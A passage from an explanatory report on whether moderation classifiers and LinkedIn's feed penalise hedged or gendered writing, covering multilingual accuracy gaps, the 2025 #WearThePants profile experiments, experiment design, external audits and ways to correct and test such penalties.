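| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 0.84 | 60.7% | 0.7% | 0.87 |
| Spanish | 30.5% | 9.3% | 0.81 | 63.5% | 4.3% | 0.82 |
| German | 31.0% | 15.9% | 0.78 | 65.4% | 5.5% | 0.77 |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 0.59 | 69.0% | 15.9% | 0.59 |
| Hindi in Latin script | 19.9% | 77.1% | 0.54 | 56.7% | 40.0% | 0.54 |

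An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, so in Hindi neither model could reliably tell the hateful cases from the harmless ones. Yet both had their lowest false positive rates in Hindi, because they flagged fewer cases of both kinds. Comparing only false positive rates would therefore make the models look fairest to Hindi speakers. False positive rates would be lower for everyday posts, since the harmless cases were deliberately difficult and the guard models were designed for requests to chatbots.

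Results on real tweets are also uneven. Tonneau and colleagues found that classifiers performed especially badly in non-European languages. The classifiers did worse in English than in several other European languages, so a large supply of training data doesn't guarantee accuracy. GPT-5.1, a leading model at the time but since superseded, detected most hateful tweets only by also flagging many harmless ones.

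Training a model on the languages it will moderate can narrow the gap. *IndicGuard* (2026) presents a guard model for English and ten Indian languages, and reports an average F1 score (which combines precision and the true positive rate) only about 0.01 lower in the Indian languages than in English. The developers tested the model themselves, on chatbot conversations, so it might do less well on posts.

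#### Scores that mean different things

The same toxicity score can mean different things in different languages. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) ran German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines through Perspective, then translated them into English and scored them again. The median score was 0.132 in German and 0.012 in English. On average, a platform would have moderated four times as many tweets and users in German as in English translation. The difference probably came from the German model rather than from translation softening the tweets, because Italian tweets scored almost the same before and after translation.

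Such differences also change how many posts a style penalty affects. Suppose hedging adds 0.05 to every score and the platform acts on posts that score above 0.70. If 1% of acceptable English posts and 4% of acceptable German posts score between 0.65 and 0.70, hedging wrongly flags an extra 1% of acceptable posts in English and 4% in German. An investigator should therefore measure the penalty separately in each language, in scores and in decisions. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) similarly recommends setting the threshold for human review separately for each language, because pooled figures hide the differences.

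Comparing many languages also produces gaps by chance. Sabadin and colleagues simulated ten languages, each with a true error rate of 10%. With 100 cases per language, the highest and lowest observed error rates differed by 9.2 percentage points on average. Even with 800 cases, the difference was 3.3 points. To see how large a gap chance would produce in real data, an investigator can shuffle the language labels many times and recalculate the gap each time.

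#### Grammar and gendered style

Nogara and colleagues cite research in which Perspective's score changed significantly when a sentence switched from active to passive voice or its words were reordered. A moderation model's score can therefore depend on phrasing even when the meaning stays the same. But neither change involves hedging, and the finding doesn't show which persuasive styles would score higher or lower.

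No published study seems to have tested whether grammatical gender shifts moderation scores. The nearest evidence comes from machine translation. *ReSeTOX* (2023), a method for reducing toxic translations, detects toxicity with a word list that includes every inflected form of each word. A list of only masculine forms would miss many insults aimed at women. But in Spanish, the ending of an insult usually shows the gender of its target, while the ending in "no estoy seguro/segura" ("I'm not sure") shows the writer's. Listing every form of each insult therefore doesn't show whether a model treats women's and men's hedges alike.

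There also seems to be no published test of whether politeness forms in languages such as Japanese and Korean shift moderation scores, or of whether moderation systems penalise gendered persuasive styles in any language other than English. Native speakers would need to write new pairs for these tests, because someone translating the English pairs may have to add a gendered ending or a level of politeness that the original lacks.

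## What the LinkedIn profile experiments show about testing a live platform

LinkedIn users, not researchers, made the best-known attempt to test a live system for this kind of bias. In 2025, women on the site began posting as men to find out whether their posts would reach more people. They were testing ranking, since LinkedIn left their posts up and only decided how widely to show them. Most of them measured impressions, the number of times LinkedIn displayed a post.

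### From falling reach to changed profiles

Complaints about falling reach began before the experiments. In July, Clark (2025) reported in *What's Happening With LinkedIn's Algorithm?* that users blamed the decline on LinkedIn's efforts to tackle AI-generated content. In August, Tim Jurka, a vice president of engineering at LinkedIn, wrote that the company had "more recently" introduced LLMs into the feed. Men were also affected. For *OK, what's going on with LinkedIn's algo?*, Davis (2025) spoke to one man whose engagement had halved in a few months and another whose reach had more than doubled.

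That summer two entrepreneurs, Cindy Gallop and Jane Evans, asked two men to publish the same post at the same time as they did. The women had more than 154,000 followers between them and the men about 9,400, according to Rosseinsky in *Do women really need to pretend they are men on LinkedIn*. Gallop's post reached 801 people. One of the men's posts reached 10,408, more than his number of followers.

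Because the posts had identical wording, style can't explain the difference. But the people who posted them differed in their networks and posting histories as well as gender, so the comparison can't show that gender caused it. Gallop has used LinkedIn for 20 years, and many of her followers may no longer log in.

In November, many women changed their LinkedIn profiles under the hashtag #WearThePants. The results below come from *Does white men’s content get seen by more people on LinkedIn?* (Davis, Rosseinsky and Hinchliffe, 2025), *Why women on LinkedIn are masquerading as men* (Telford), and *What women ‘bro-coding’ their LinkedIn profiles says about Europe’s tech industry* (Sifted, 2025).

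| Participant | What she changed | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Rosie Taylor | Gender setting | Reach up 220% |
| Chelsea Ranger | Gender setting | Impressions up 914% in two weeks |
| Felice Ayling | Gender setting | Impressions more than doubled over about three months |
| Lucy Ferguson | Name, for 24 hours | Impressions up 818% on the previous seven days |
| "Michelle" (a pseudonym) | Gender setting, name and tone | Impressions up 200% |
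| Megan Cornish | Gender setting, profile wording and older posts | Impressions up about fourfold in a week |
| Cass Cooper, who is Black | Profile made to look like a white man's, then a Black man's | Reach fell both times, further as a Black man |

Sifted reported that some men who switched their gender setting to female lost engagement, while others noticed little or no change. Telford reviewed hundreds of posts and comments and also found users of both sexes whose visibility had barely changed.

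Cornish's test is the most relevant to style. She works in mental health communications and asked ChatGPT to make her profile more "male coded". It replaced words such as "communicator" with language about "driving ethical growth". Her relational introduction, a personal story that began "I started out as a licensed clinical social worker, doing school-based therapy", became an agentic one describing someone who "builds and scales ethical mental health brands".

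The title *How Changing 1 Detail Led This Founder to a 400 Percent Boost* credits a single change, but Cornish had changed her gender setting, profile headline and About section and rewritten several older posts. The size of the increase is also uncertain. Telford reported that Cornish's impressions quadrupled, while Rosseinsky gave a rise of 399%, which would make them almost five times as high as before.

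Cornish then wrote a post about the experiment in her own voice, and it got fewer impressions than she had become used to. She took this as further evidence about style. But Telford said the same post had gone viral, and one post is weak evidence in any case.

### LinkedIn's denial and the critics' answer

Sakshi Jain, LinkedIn's head of responsible AI, replied in a blog post on 20 November that the feed does not use gender or other demographic information as a signal. Jain wrote that LinkedIn's teams had also tested some of the posts users were comparing, and found that distribution "was not influenced by gender, pronouns, or any other demographic information". Jain added that a side-by-side comparison in which one post reaches fewer people "doesn't automatically imply unfair treatment or bias".

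LinkedIn also checks whether its feed ranks one group "systematically" lower than another, according to Social Media Today. Press accounts of these checks give no sample sizes or results, so outsiders can't tell how small a difference the checks could have detected.

The company's other explanation was competition, because members were posting 15% more than a year earlier. If people viewed the same total number of posts, that increase would reduce the average post's impressions by about 13%, but many users had reported much larger falls.

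Several critics accept that LinkedIn has no rule against women. According to an AFP story in Mathrubhumi, Malin Frithiofsson, who runs the Swedish company Daya Ventures, told followers that no line of code demotes women, but that bias can arise from training data, feedback loops and norms about what sounds professional. "Michelle" concluded that the system treated a style associated with women as "a proxy for lower value".

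Cornish's new wording could have changed what LinkedIn's feed model received, even if her gender setting did not. RecurPost's *What LinkedIn has published about how the feed ranks posts*, a compilation by a marketing software company, quotes LinkedIn's Jurka as saying that the system uses an author's experience, skills and profile content. VentureBeat reported that LinkedIn gives its newer retrieval model the post's text, information about its author and engagement counts.

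Past engagement is another possible proxy, because LinkedIn's ranking model predicts clicks, likes and comments. Sarah Dean, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Davis that the algorithm might simply be amplifying existing signals.

A description of the feed from November 2026 shows how this could happen. LinkedIn's Profile Relevance system finds posts by people a member doesn't follow. Hutchinson (2026) explains in *LinkedIn explains its improved content recommendation system* that it matches posts to members by topic, industry, seniority and other professional details. Seniority and industry both correlate somewhat with gender. A post becomes eligible only after someone unconnected to the author has liked, commented on or shared it, according to MakhanaMornings' *LinkedIn’s AI can find posts beyond your network* (2026).

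Suppose 50 unconnected people see each post by some other route, and each has a 2% chance of reacting to a direct post and a 1.6% chance of reacting to a hedged one. The direct post then has a 64% chance of qualifying and the hedged one 55%. A slight preference among readers would keep more hedged posts out of this part of the feed altogether. (The system may not have worked this way during the 2025 experiments.)

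LinkedIn and these critics can therefore both be right, because the feed may favour a style or a history of engagement that is more common among men even if gender is not a ranking signal. LinkedIn's chosen fairness criterion, predictive parity, would not necessarily reveal this, because it uses readers' reactions as the correct answer.

But proxies can't explain the increases for women who changed only their gender setting. Their wording and past engagement stayed the same, and readers apparently can't see the setting. Either something unrelated to the change caused the increases, or LinkedIn's denial is false.

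### What the experiments could not separate

Cornish and "Michelle" each changed their gender setting and their wording together, so the effects of the two changes cannot be separated in their results. "Michelle" reported a 200% rise in impressions but only a 27% rise in engagement, so her engagement per impression fell by about 58%. Her wider reach is therefore unlikely to have come from more enthusiastic readers, though a wider audience often responds less.

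Topic and novelty are also hard to rule out. A post about sexism on LinkedIn would have interested many people in November 2025, whoever wrote it. Some participants were posting for the first time in a while, which the algorithm may have rewarded.

Ayling's result is harder to attribute to novelty. She changed her setting in the summer, forgot about it within a day and kept writing as before. But she looked at her statistics only after hearing about other women's results, and LinkedIn was changing its feed during the same months.

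LinkedIn may even have switched ranking models during the November experiments. RecurPost quotes a paper, submitted in February 2026, in which LinkedIn's engineers report that a new model had served most feed traffic "for over three months". The engineers revised the paper in May, but if the February version included that wording, the switch came no later than mid-November.

#### Reversion after a bad month

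People are most likely to try an experiment after their posts have done badly. Some of those posts did badly by chance, so the next ones will tend to do better even if changing the profile has no effect.

One author's posts can vary enormously in reach. The researcher J. Nathan Matias complained in September 2026 that only 65 of the 10,200 impressions his LinkedIn posts received in a week went to a post about what he considered an important article by a colleague (Matias, 2026).

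Suppose the natural logarithm of a post's impressions has a standard deviation of 1. About two thirds of an author's posts will then get between 0.37 and 2.7 times her typical number. The worst of eight posts will typically be about 1.4 standard deviations below her usual level. If she changes her profile after that post, the next one will typically get about four times as many impressions (e^1.4), even if the change did nothing.

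This example uses single posts, and totals for a whole week or month would vary less. Reversion also explains little if someone's reach has fallen permanently, as Gallop's may have.

#### Selective reporting

A woman whose impressions quadruple after a profile change is probably more likely to post about it than one whose impressions stay the same. Suppose 1,000 people each compare one post before the change with one after it, and the change has no effect. With the same standard deviation, about 160 of them will see at least a fourfold rise, and about 160 will see a fall to a quarter or less. If mainly the first group posts its results, most of the published comparisons will appear to show that the change increases impressions.

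A withdrawn report put the gap in reach between women and men at 25 to 30%. This figure is more believable than a ninefold increase, but it is unsupported without a primary source showing how it was measured.

### A better experiment

An investigator could recruit several hundred women and men before telling them which changes to make. Each participant would write a direct and a hedged version of every post, with the same content, and a computer would randomly choose which one to publish. The computer would also randomly set the gender on each participant's profile to male or female for each two-week period, while the name, photo and rest of the profile stayed the same. On average, random assignment would spread unlucky months, topical posts and changes to the feed evenly across the conditions.

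The investigator could then estimate

log(impressions) = author's usual level + βH + γG + δHG + random variation

where H is ½ for a hedged post and −½ for a direct one, and G is ½ under the male setting and −½ under the female one. In this formula β is the average effect of hedging, γ is the average effect of the male setting, and δ measures how much the effect of hedging depends on the setting. LinkedIn's denial implies that γ and δ are zero. The critics' argument about style implies that β is negative. An experiment like this could confirm both.

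Impressions still reflect both LinkedIn's decisions and readers' reactions, because an early like can lead the feed to show a post to more people. The best measure is therefore the score the ranking model gives a post before anyone has seen it. LinkedIn could score the hedged and direct versions of a post without publishing either. Outsiders would have to use impressions from the first hour or so, which already reflect some reactions. If hedged and direct posts get similar numbers of impressions at first and then diverge, readers' reactions are the more likely cause.

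#### How many posts?

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the investigator needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d²

posts in each of two groups. Here σ is the standard deviation of log impressions, after allowing for each author's usual level, and d is the logarithm of the ratio to be detected. If σ is 1, detecting a 20% difference requires 15.7 / (log 1.2)², or about 470 posts per group. A fourfold difference requires 15.7 / (log 4)², or about eight.

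The same 940 posts can test both style and the gender setting, because each post has a style and a gender setting. Testing whether the effect of hedging depends on the gender setting takes about four times as many posts, roughly 3,800 in total, to detect a difference of the same size.

One person could publish eight posts per group, so a small sample was not the main problem with the fourfold results. Even if 100,000 women changed their setting and their wording at the same time, the investigator could estimate the combined effect very precisely but still wouldn't know which change mattered.

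### Outside tests of ranking

*An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (Behzad, Devic and colleagues, 2025) is a much more systematic audit of another part of LinkedIn, the tool recruiters use to find candidates. The researchers worked without LinkedIn's permission, using a $170-a-month subscription, and collected data on about 26,000 candidates from 78 searches. They inferred gender from first names, and the inferred genders matched their own reading of 5,700 profiles 95% of the time.

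The audit could check a public claim from 2019, when LinkedIn said it re-ranked search results so that women's share of the top results matched their share of all the candidates found. If 40% of the candidates are women, for example, the top 25 should include ten. LinkedIn's denial about the feed does not cover this search tool, in which the company has deliberately used gender to balance the results.

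To measure any imbalance, LinkedIn and the auditors used

skew = log(group's share of the top k results / group's share of all results)

and took the lower of the values for women and men. Zero means perfect balance, and eight women instead of ten in the top 25 gives log(0.8), or −0.22. LinkedIn had reported an average of −0.011 for the top 100, which means that the less favoured group had about 99% of its expected share.

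Behzad and colleagues found significantly worse values at every page break through rank 100. Women were under-represented mainly in the first 25 results, and the imbalance had almost disappeared by ranks 75 to 100. Random mistakes in guessing gender would make this measure look worse even for a balanced list, but they wouldn't explain why women consistently had the lower value. The direction of the result is therefore more convincing than its exact size.

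The auditors also repeated searches over five days. Women dropped out of the top 25 and top 50 about seven percentage points more often than men. The auditors couldn't tell whether these candidates dropped out because they had found jobs or because the algorithm had reshuffled them. Their strictest test of skew used only 12 searches.

The audit of LinkedIn's Talent Search shows that outsiders can check a platform's specific claim without its help, but only to a limited extent. It provides no evidence about hedging, because Talent Search ranks people, not posts. Behzad and colleagues wanted to create artificial profiles that differed in one respect, but LinkedIn's spam detection and identity checks got in the way. They asked LinkedIn to allow test accounts that real recruiters would never see. An experiment on the feed would face the same obstacle, which is a good reason to use real volunteers.

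#### Identical posts on Bluesky

*Whose Posts Get Ranked* (Wang and Singhal, 2026) repeated Gallop and Evans's comparison on a large scale on Bluesky, a social network where anyone can run a custom feed with its own ranking algorithm. Wang and Singhal recorded the top 50 posts in 1,366 of these feeds about every ten minutes and looked for identical texts that different users had posted within two hours of each other. They found 64,853 sets of matching posts, most of them headlines, fan hashtags and greetings.

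In 33% of the sets, one copy appeared in the top 50 and another did not. This difference was related to whether the feed had shown the author's posts before. When one author was a newcomer, meaning the feed had not shown their posts before, and the other was not, the newcomer's copy ranked higher only 16% of the time. Even when the newcomer had more followers, the other author's copy ranked higher in 74% of the comparisons.

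Wang and Singhal found that identical posts often get very different exposure, and that a larger following doesn't prevent this. Their results make Gallop's much less surprising, although the study did not look at gender and LinkedIn's feed works differently. The link between an author's history and exposure also fits Dean's suggestion that feeds amplify past responses, but the study could not establish that the history caused the difference.

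*Gender Bias in YouTube Exposure* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used automated accounts with male and female profiles and found that YouTube recommended different political content to the two groups. The study provides evidence about what women and men are shown, but not about how widely their own posts are distributed.

### Getting data from the platform

LinkedIn has already let outsiders analyse its feed without giving them the data. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (Wagh, Stibler and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit in which researchers sent their analysis code to LinkedIn, where it ran on records of 70 million feed ranking events. The researchers saw only summary results, with random noise added to protect individuals.

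The audit examined industries and job advertisements, not gender. Its main published result was that technology, finance and law appeared two to three times as often as their share of US employment would predict. This reflects who posts on LinkedIn, so it doesn't show that the ranking algorithm favours those industries. The researchers wrote their code using practice data, but the real data contained many more extreme values. A similar study of reach is likely to have the same problem.

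The EU's Digital Services Act makes researchers less dependent on a platform's goodwill for data. Those who qualify can request publicly accessible data from platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the European Commission designated LinkedIn as one of these in 2023. On LinkedIn, this data would include the text of public posts and their visible reactions, but not impressions, which only the author can see.

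Researchers need approval from a national regulator to get data that isn't public. For LinkedIn, the regulator is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. Researchers have been able to apply since October 2025. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. Their research must concern systemic risks in the EU, which include harm to the right to non-discrimination. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request if it doesn't have the data or if access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets.

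A useful data request would include each post's text, first ranking score and hourly impressions, along with the author's self-reported gender. The law gives researchers access to data but doesn't let them make LinkedIn run an experiment. They could still recruit volunteers, randomise the style and gender setting themselves, and request the ranking scores for the volunteers' posts.

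## Correcting a penalty and checking the result

A platform that finds a style penalty can change the training data, the training method, the prompt or the threshold. A correction only helps if it addresses the cause of the penalty. The matches between causes and remedies below are inferred from how each remedy works, since no one seems to have compared the remedies on hedged text.

| Cause of the penalty | Remedy aimed at it | Remedy likely to miss it |
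|---|---|---|
| Annotators marked hedged posts down | New labels under clearer instructions | Training pairs that copy the old labels |
| Hedges happened to be common among flagged training posts | Matched pairs in the training data | New annotators, because the labels were right |
| The model predicts clicks or replies | A different target, or data from posts shown in random order | New annotators |
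| An LLM learned to prefer confident text | Retraining on pairs, or a more precise prompt | New labels that the LLM never trains on |

### New labels

To relabel, a platform has several people judge its hedged training posts again, mixed with some direct ones. The instructions might tell them to judge what a post claims and asks for, and to ignore how sure the writer sounds. The sample needs to include hedged posts that the first annotators accepted as well as those they flagged. If people recheck only the flagged posts, labels can only change from flagged to accepted, and the correction may go too far.

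The best evidence concerns African American English, which toxicity models flag too often. Sabadin and colleagues cite an experiment in which annotators who learned a tweet's likely dialect were significantly less likely to call it offensive. Better instructions can therefore change labels even if the annotators stay the same.

*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) compared relabelling with other methods. The original model wrongly flagged 16.8% of acceptable tweets in the dialect. Correcting the labels automatically reduced this to 12.7%, the best result in the comparison. The F1 score fell from 92.3 to 91.6. Training only on the third of the data that was hardest for the model, a method meant to reduce its reliance on chance associations, lowered the rate to 13.7%. But on tweets by people who had stated their race, the automatic methods did not consistently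 narrow the gap between how often Black and white authors were flagged. Correcting a penalty on hedges might likewise do little to narrow the gap between women and men.

A platform can also change whose judgements count without collecting new ones. *Jury Learning* (2022) presents a model that predicts how each annotator would rate a comment, so a moderator can choose a "jury" of twelve and use its predicted verdict. Sixteen online community moderators chose juries far more varied than the original annotators. On average, their juries reversed 13.6% of a standard classifier's decisions, mostly on comments that divided annotators. The study doesn't show that the new decisions were better.

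For hedges, choosing jurors by gender would probably achieve little. The standard classifier's predictions of individual ratings were off by an average of 0.90 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Knowing annotators' demographic groups reduced the error to 0.81, and knowing the individuals as well reduced it to 0.61, so most of the improvement came from accounting for differences between people within the same group. In Chen and Lee's simulation, a representative pool still left Black users and lesbian, gay and bisexual users with the least protection. It makes more sense to pick annotators who have rated matched pairs equally, whatever their gender.

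### Matched pairs in the training data

Another remedy is to add a rewritten copy of each training post, with the same label but the opposite style. In the earlier spam example, 300 of 1,000 spam posts and 100 of 1,000 acceptable posts contained "I think". After the copies are added, 1,000 of the 2,000 posts in each group contain it (for spam, 300 originals and 700 copies), so the phrase no longer carries any information about whether a post is spam.

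Each twin has the same label as its original, so any labelling mistake is copied too. If an annotator wrongly flagged a hedged bakery recommendation, the training data now also contains a wrongly flagged direct version. A model trained on both would treat the two styles more equally, but it would be too harsh on both.

In practice the method has been weaker than expected from the arithmetic. Garg and colleagues tried it on a toxicity model, using their swapped identity words. The average score difference between the two versions of a non-toxic comment fell only from 0.140 to 0.127. On simple template sentences, the difference rose from 0.180 to 0.226.

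Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had more success with reward models. They added training pairs in which one answer was needlessly long, vague, flattering or full of jargon, or had unnecessary lists, and labelled that answer as worse. The models' disagreement with the majority of human judges fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with little change in general performance. This is only indirect support for correcting a hedging penalty in the same way, because the pairs trained the models to score a feature lower, while pairs for hedging would have to train a model to ignore it.

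### Requiring the same score

A platform can instead build the requirement into training. Garg and colleagues minimised

ordinary error + λ × average |g(x) − g(x′)|

where x and x′ are the two versions of a text and g is the model's score before conversion to a probability. A larger λ puts more weight on equal scores. With λ at 5, the average difference on non-toxic comments fell from 0.140 to 0.002, and the model's overall ability to rank toxic comments above acceptable ones barely changed.

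But the correction had little effect on words that were not in the training pairs, for which the difference fell only from 0.091 to 0.076. A model trained on "I think" and "perhaps" may still penalise "I could be wrong, but".

The correction also made the model miss more abuse. Among comments with identity words, the corrected model missed 83 toxic ones that the original had caught, and caught 20 that the original had missed. In 27 of the 83, the identity word itself affected whether the comment was toxic. Garg and colleagues tried to prevent this by applying the equal-score term only to non-toxic comments, but the score difference on toxic comments still shrank from 0.241 to 0.029. A platform that wants its model to ignore hedges only in acceptable posts may therefore find that the model ignores them in unacceptable posts too.

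Equal scores can also both be wrong. When Garg and colleagues replaced identity words with a placeholder, the model gave "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" the same toxicity score, 0.61, so it would flag both at a threshold of 0.5. In an extreme case from medical imaging, *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a model trained only for consistency learned to give the same answer to every question. The remedy was to reward correct answers as well, but Kharchenko and colleagues did not do this in their retraining.

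A placeholder would work even less well for hedges, because the model could still detect that a hedge was there. Deleting hedges before scoring avoids this problem but leaves other signs of a style that Van Koevering and Field could detect almost perfectly inside a small model.

#### A test on guard models

In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) ran the test closest to moderation, studying how six open guard models scored chatbots' answers. They used a small LLM to paraphrase each answer, then trained the guard models to move the scores of all the versions towards a shared target.

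Before training, at least one paraphrase changed the verdict for 24% to 83% of the answers a model had scored as borderline, but for less than 1% of those it had scored as clearly safe. This supports the earlier point that style matters mainly near the threshold.

Training reduced the average rate of changed verdicts by 45% to 81%, depending on the model. Accuracy rose by one to three percentage points in five models and was almost unchanged in the sixth. When Pinneri and Louizos used the average score as the training target, the models became more consistent partly by labelling more answers safe, and accuracy fell. They got better results with a target that usually leaned towards the less safe scores.

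They also report that the benefit extended to styles absent from training, such as legalese and pirate talk, but their figures are mixed. Among answers scored as clearly safe, the share whose verdict changed rose from 6.5% to 10.0% in LLaMA Guard and from 18.9% to 26.9% in Granite Guardian. General paraphrases are therefore no substitute for pairs that contain hedges.

### Rewriting the prompt

If an LLM enforces a written rule, the cheapest remedy is to add a sentence such as:

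> Treat "I think" and "perhaps" as politeness unless this rule depends on how certain the writer is.

Telling a model to ignore style often isn't enough to remove a style penalty. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, had two LLMs grade students' answers out of ten, with instructions not to penalise writing style or informal language. Essays rewritten informally still scored 1.90 points lower with Llama 3.3 70B and 1.20 lower with Qwen 2.5 72B. There was almost no penalty in maths and programming, which fits the idea that precise criteria leave less room for style. The researchers did not run the test without the instructions, so the instructions may have helped somewhat.

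The same wording can also work on one model and fail on another. In *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026), a prompt that told the model to act as an unbiased linguist reduced dialect bias in Claude Haiku but not in Llama 3.2. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made Llama 3.2's bias worse. Soumik found that combining a scoring guide, written reasoning and a second run with the answers in reverse order raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human judges by 11.5 percentage points but did not significantly improve GPT-4o's.

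#### The reclaimed-slur audit

The closest evidence from moderation is Chance and Chang's November 2026 audit. They asked models whether each slur was reclaimed or derogatory, first with a short prompt and then with one that defined both terms.

| System | Built for moderation? | Effect of the longer prompt on identifying reclaimed use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | Better |
| Gemma 2 | No | Better |
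| Llama 3 | No | Worse |
| WildChat | No | Worse |
| Omni-Moderation | Yes | Better |
| ShieldGemma | Yes | Better |
| LlamaGuard 3 | Yes | Not steerable |
| WildGuard | Yes | Not steerable |

Where the longer prompt helped, F1 rose by 0.11 to 0.27, but only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation became more accurate than always answering "reclaimed", which would have been right about 59% of the time. The Omni-Moderation result is hard to interpret because the paper describes the system both as returning scores and as writing explanations. When their answers changed, Gemma 2 mostly corrected mistakes, while Llama 3 and WildChat mostly made new ones.

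Whether a system took its policy from the prompt mattered more for correcting errors than whether it was built for moderation. Being built for moderation made no consistent difference. ShieldGemma did better than Gemma 2, the general model it is based on, but LlamaGuard 3 was about level with Llama 3. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use, though its developers designed it for requests to chatbots.

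Part of the improvement may come from giving models the same instruction as the human annotators, rather than from the definitions. The longer prompt, unlike the short one, also told models to assume that the author belonged to the community, as the annotators had been asked to do.

ShieldGemma's F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64, largely because its scores fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang conclude that it did not get better at telling the two apart, though the larger fall for reclaimed uses suggests it may have improved slightly. A prompt about hedges could have a similar effect. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 10% of hedged posts and 4% of direct ones, and a new prompt reduces these to 7% and 1%. The style penalty is still six percentage points, and the filter may now miss more spam.

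The prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. Words from the prompt's definitions, such as "camaraderie", appeared throughout the explanations, regardless of which slur the post contained. An LLM that describes a hedge as "mere politeness" may only be repeating its prompt, so its explanation is not evidence that the penalty is gone.

These lessons about testing also apply to hedging, but the effect sizes do not. Whether a slur is reclaimed often depends on who wrote it, which may not be clear from the text. The purpose of a hedge is usually easier to see in the sentence itself, so instructions about hedges might work better.

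### Separate thresholds

A more lenient threshold for women's posts could close the gap between women and men but would still penalise the style, as in the Social Norm Bias study. Suppose the new threshold in the earlier example cut wrong flags by the same proportion for women's hedged posts and their other posts, lowering women's overall false positive rate from 7.0% to the men's 6.4%. The rate would still be 9.1% for women's hedged posts and 3.7% for their other posts, and it would stay at 10% for men's hedged posts.

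Bakalar and colleagues point out that a platform can treat one group's posts more leniently without treating other groups more harshly. Readers would then see more rule-breaking posts. A man whose post is removed when a woman's identical post stays up could still complain of direct sex discrimination, which UK law generally doesn't allow an organisation to justify. The Equality Act permits some proportionate "positive action" for disadvantaged groups, but it is unclear whether a moderation threshold would qualify.

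The platform would also need to know every user's gender and choose a threshold for non-binary users. Spammers could select whichever gender had the most lenient threshold.

Adjusting scores by style avoids these problems. If hedging adds about 0.05 to every score, the platform can subtract 0.05 from hedged posts, including men's. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) suggests a similar correction for a consistent gap between writers with different first languages, but only after establishing that the gap reflects bias and not proficiency. The adjustment fails if the effect of hedging varies. If a spam post scores 0.73 with or without "I think", adding the phrase would lower its adjusted score to 0.68, below a threshold of 0.70.

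### What a model loses by ignoring hedges

A model trained to ignore hedges would treat "I think you can take both tablets together" the same as a pharmacist's unhedged answer. The platform should therefore correct the penalty only for rules where the writer's certainty doesn't matter.

Veiled promotion is a harder problem, because a friend-to-friend style can be a real clue to hidden advertising. A model that ignores it will miss more advertisements unless it has another clue to use. The 2021 comparison of debiasing methods gives an idea of the possible loss of accuracy. Training a model to rely less on swear words reduced false positives on tweets containing them from 64.7% to 43.7%, but lowered overall accuracy from 94.2% to 89.7%.

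Spammers may also adopt whatever style a platform favours. They gain nothing by hedging if hedged and direct spam score the same, but they benefit if the correction overshoots or if the old model caught them mainly by their chatty tone. The platform can reduce this risk by including hedged spam in the training pairs, labelled as spam.

### Asking women to write more assertively

A person can sometimes raise her score by dropping hedges, as the simulated job interviews showed. But whether this helps depends on what the classifier is deciding, since a direct recommendation might score well on a quality model and also trigger a filter for promotional content.

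The advice also leaves the model unchanged and could make matters worse for writers who don't follow it. Suppose 50 of 1,000 hedged posts are spam, or 5%. If the writers of half the 950 honest posts stop hedging, 50 of the remaining 525 hedged posts are spam, or 9.5%. A model retrained on these posts would be more likely to treat hedging as a sign of spam.

Readers' reactions also matter. *The subtle suspension of backlash* (2016) is a meta-analysis by Williams and Tiedens of how people judge women and men who behave dominantly. Dominance slightly reduced women's likability relative to men's (d = −0.19). The effect on outcomes such as willingness to hire was larger (d = −0.58), and there was no real difference in perceived competence.

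The penalty depended on how openly people showed dominance. For explicit forms such as direct demands, the effect on likability was −0.28. By the conversion used earlier, people would prefer a random dominant woman to a random dominant man about 42% of the time. For implicit forms such as eye contact, the effect was close to zero (0.03). Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015) accordingly reports advice to use posture and facial expression instead of commands. That advice is little help with a text post such as "Email your councillor before Thursday", which can't convey either. Williams and Tiedens also acknowledge that such tactics don't solve the systemic problem, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Leading While Female*.

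A style that mixes agentic and communal language may be safer. In a 2001 experiment by Rudman and Glick, students chose applicants for a managerial job. When the job description was "feminized", they discriminated against an agentic woman because she seemed not nice enough, but not against women who combined agentic and communal traits. This suggests keeping "we" and "together" while dropping "I think", although the study did not test posts.

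The evidence is mixed. Bongiorno and colleagues found that audiences liked a tentative female politician less than an assertive one. A woman deciding how to write therefore takes a risk with both her readers and the classifier. A platform that fixes its classifier can at least remove the risk from the classifier.

### An acceptance test

Before releasing a corrected model, the platform should set its tolerances and run these checks:

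1. Repeat the matched pairs on unseen posts, including hedges that the correction did not use. The model passes only if the whole confidence interval for the penalty lies below the tolerance. A result that is merely "not significant" may come from too small a test. If the true penalty is zero and style still changes 2% of decisions, about 1,570 pairs give an 80% chance of passing with a tolerance of one percentage point.

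2. Compare false positive and false negative rates for women and men who have stated their gender, at the live threshold. Add a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold, as Hartmann and colleagues did in their 2025 audit. A model that has simply become lenient will pass the first check and fail this one.

3. Run new pairs by native speakers in every language the model covers. Success in English says little about a Spanish hedge with a gendered ending or a Korean politeness form.

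4. Watch appeals after release, but don't treat them as a count of errors. Suppose the model removes 1,000 hedged and 1,000 direct posts. Writers appeal against 50 of the hedged removals and win 30, and against 100 of the direct ones and win 40. Direct posts have more successful appeals, but hedged posts have the higher success rate (60% against 40%). To find out which style has more wrongful removals, reviewers need to check a random sample of each, including removals that nobody appealed. A similar sample of hedged posts left online, repeated every few months, would show whether spammers have adopted the style.
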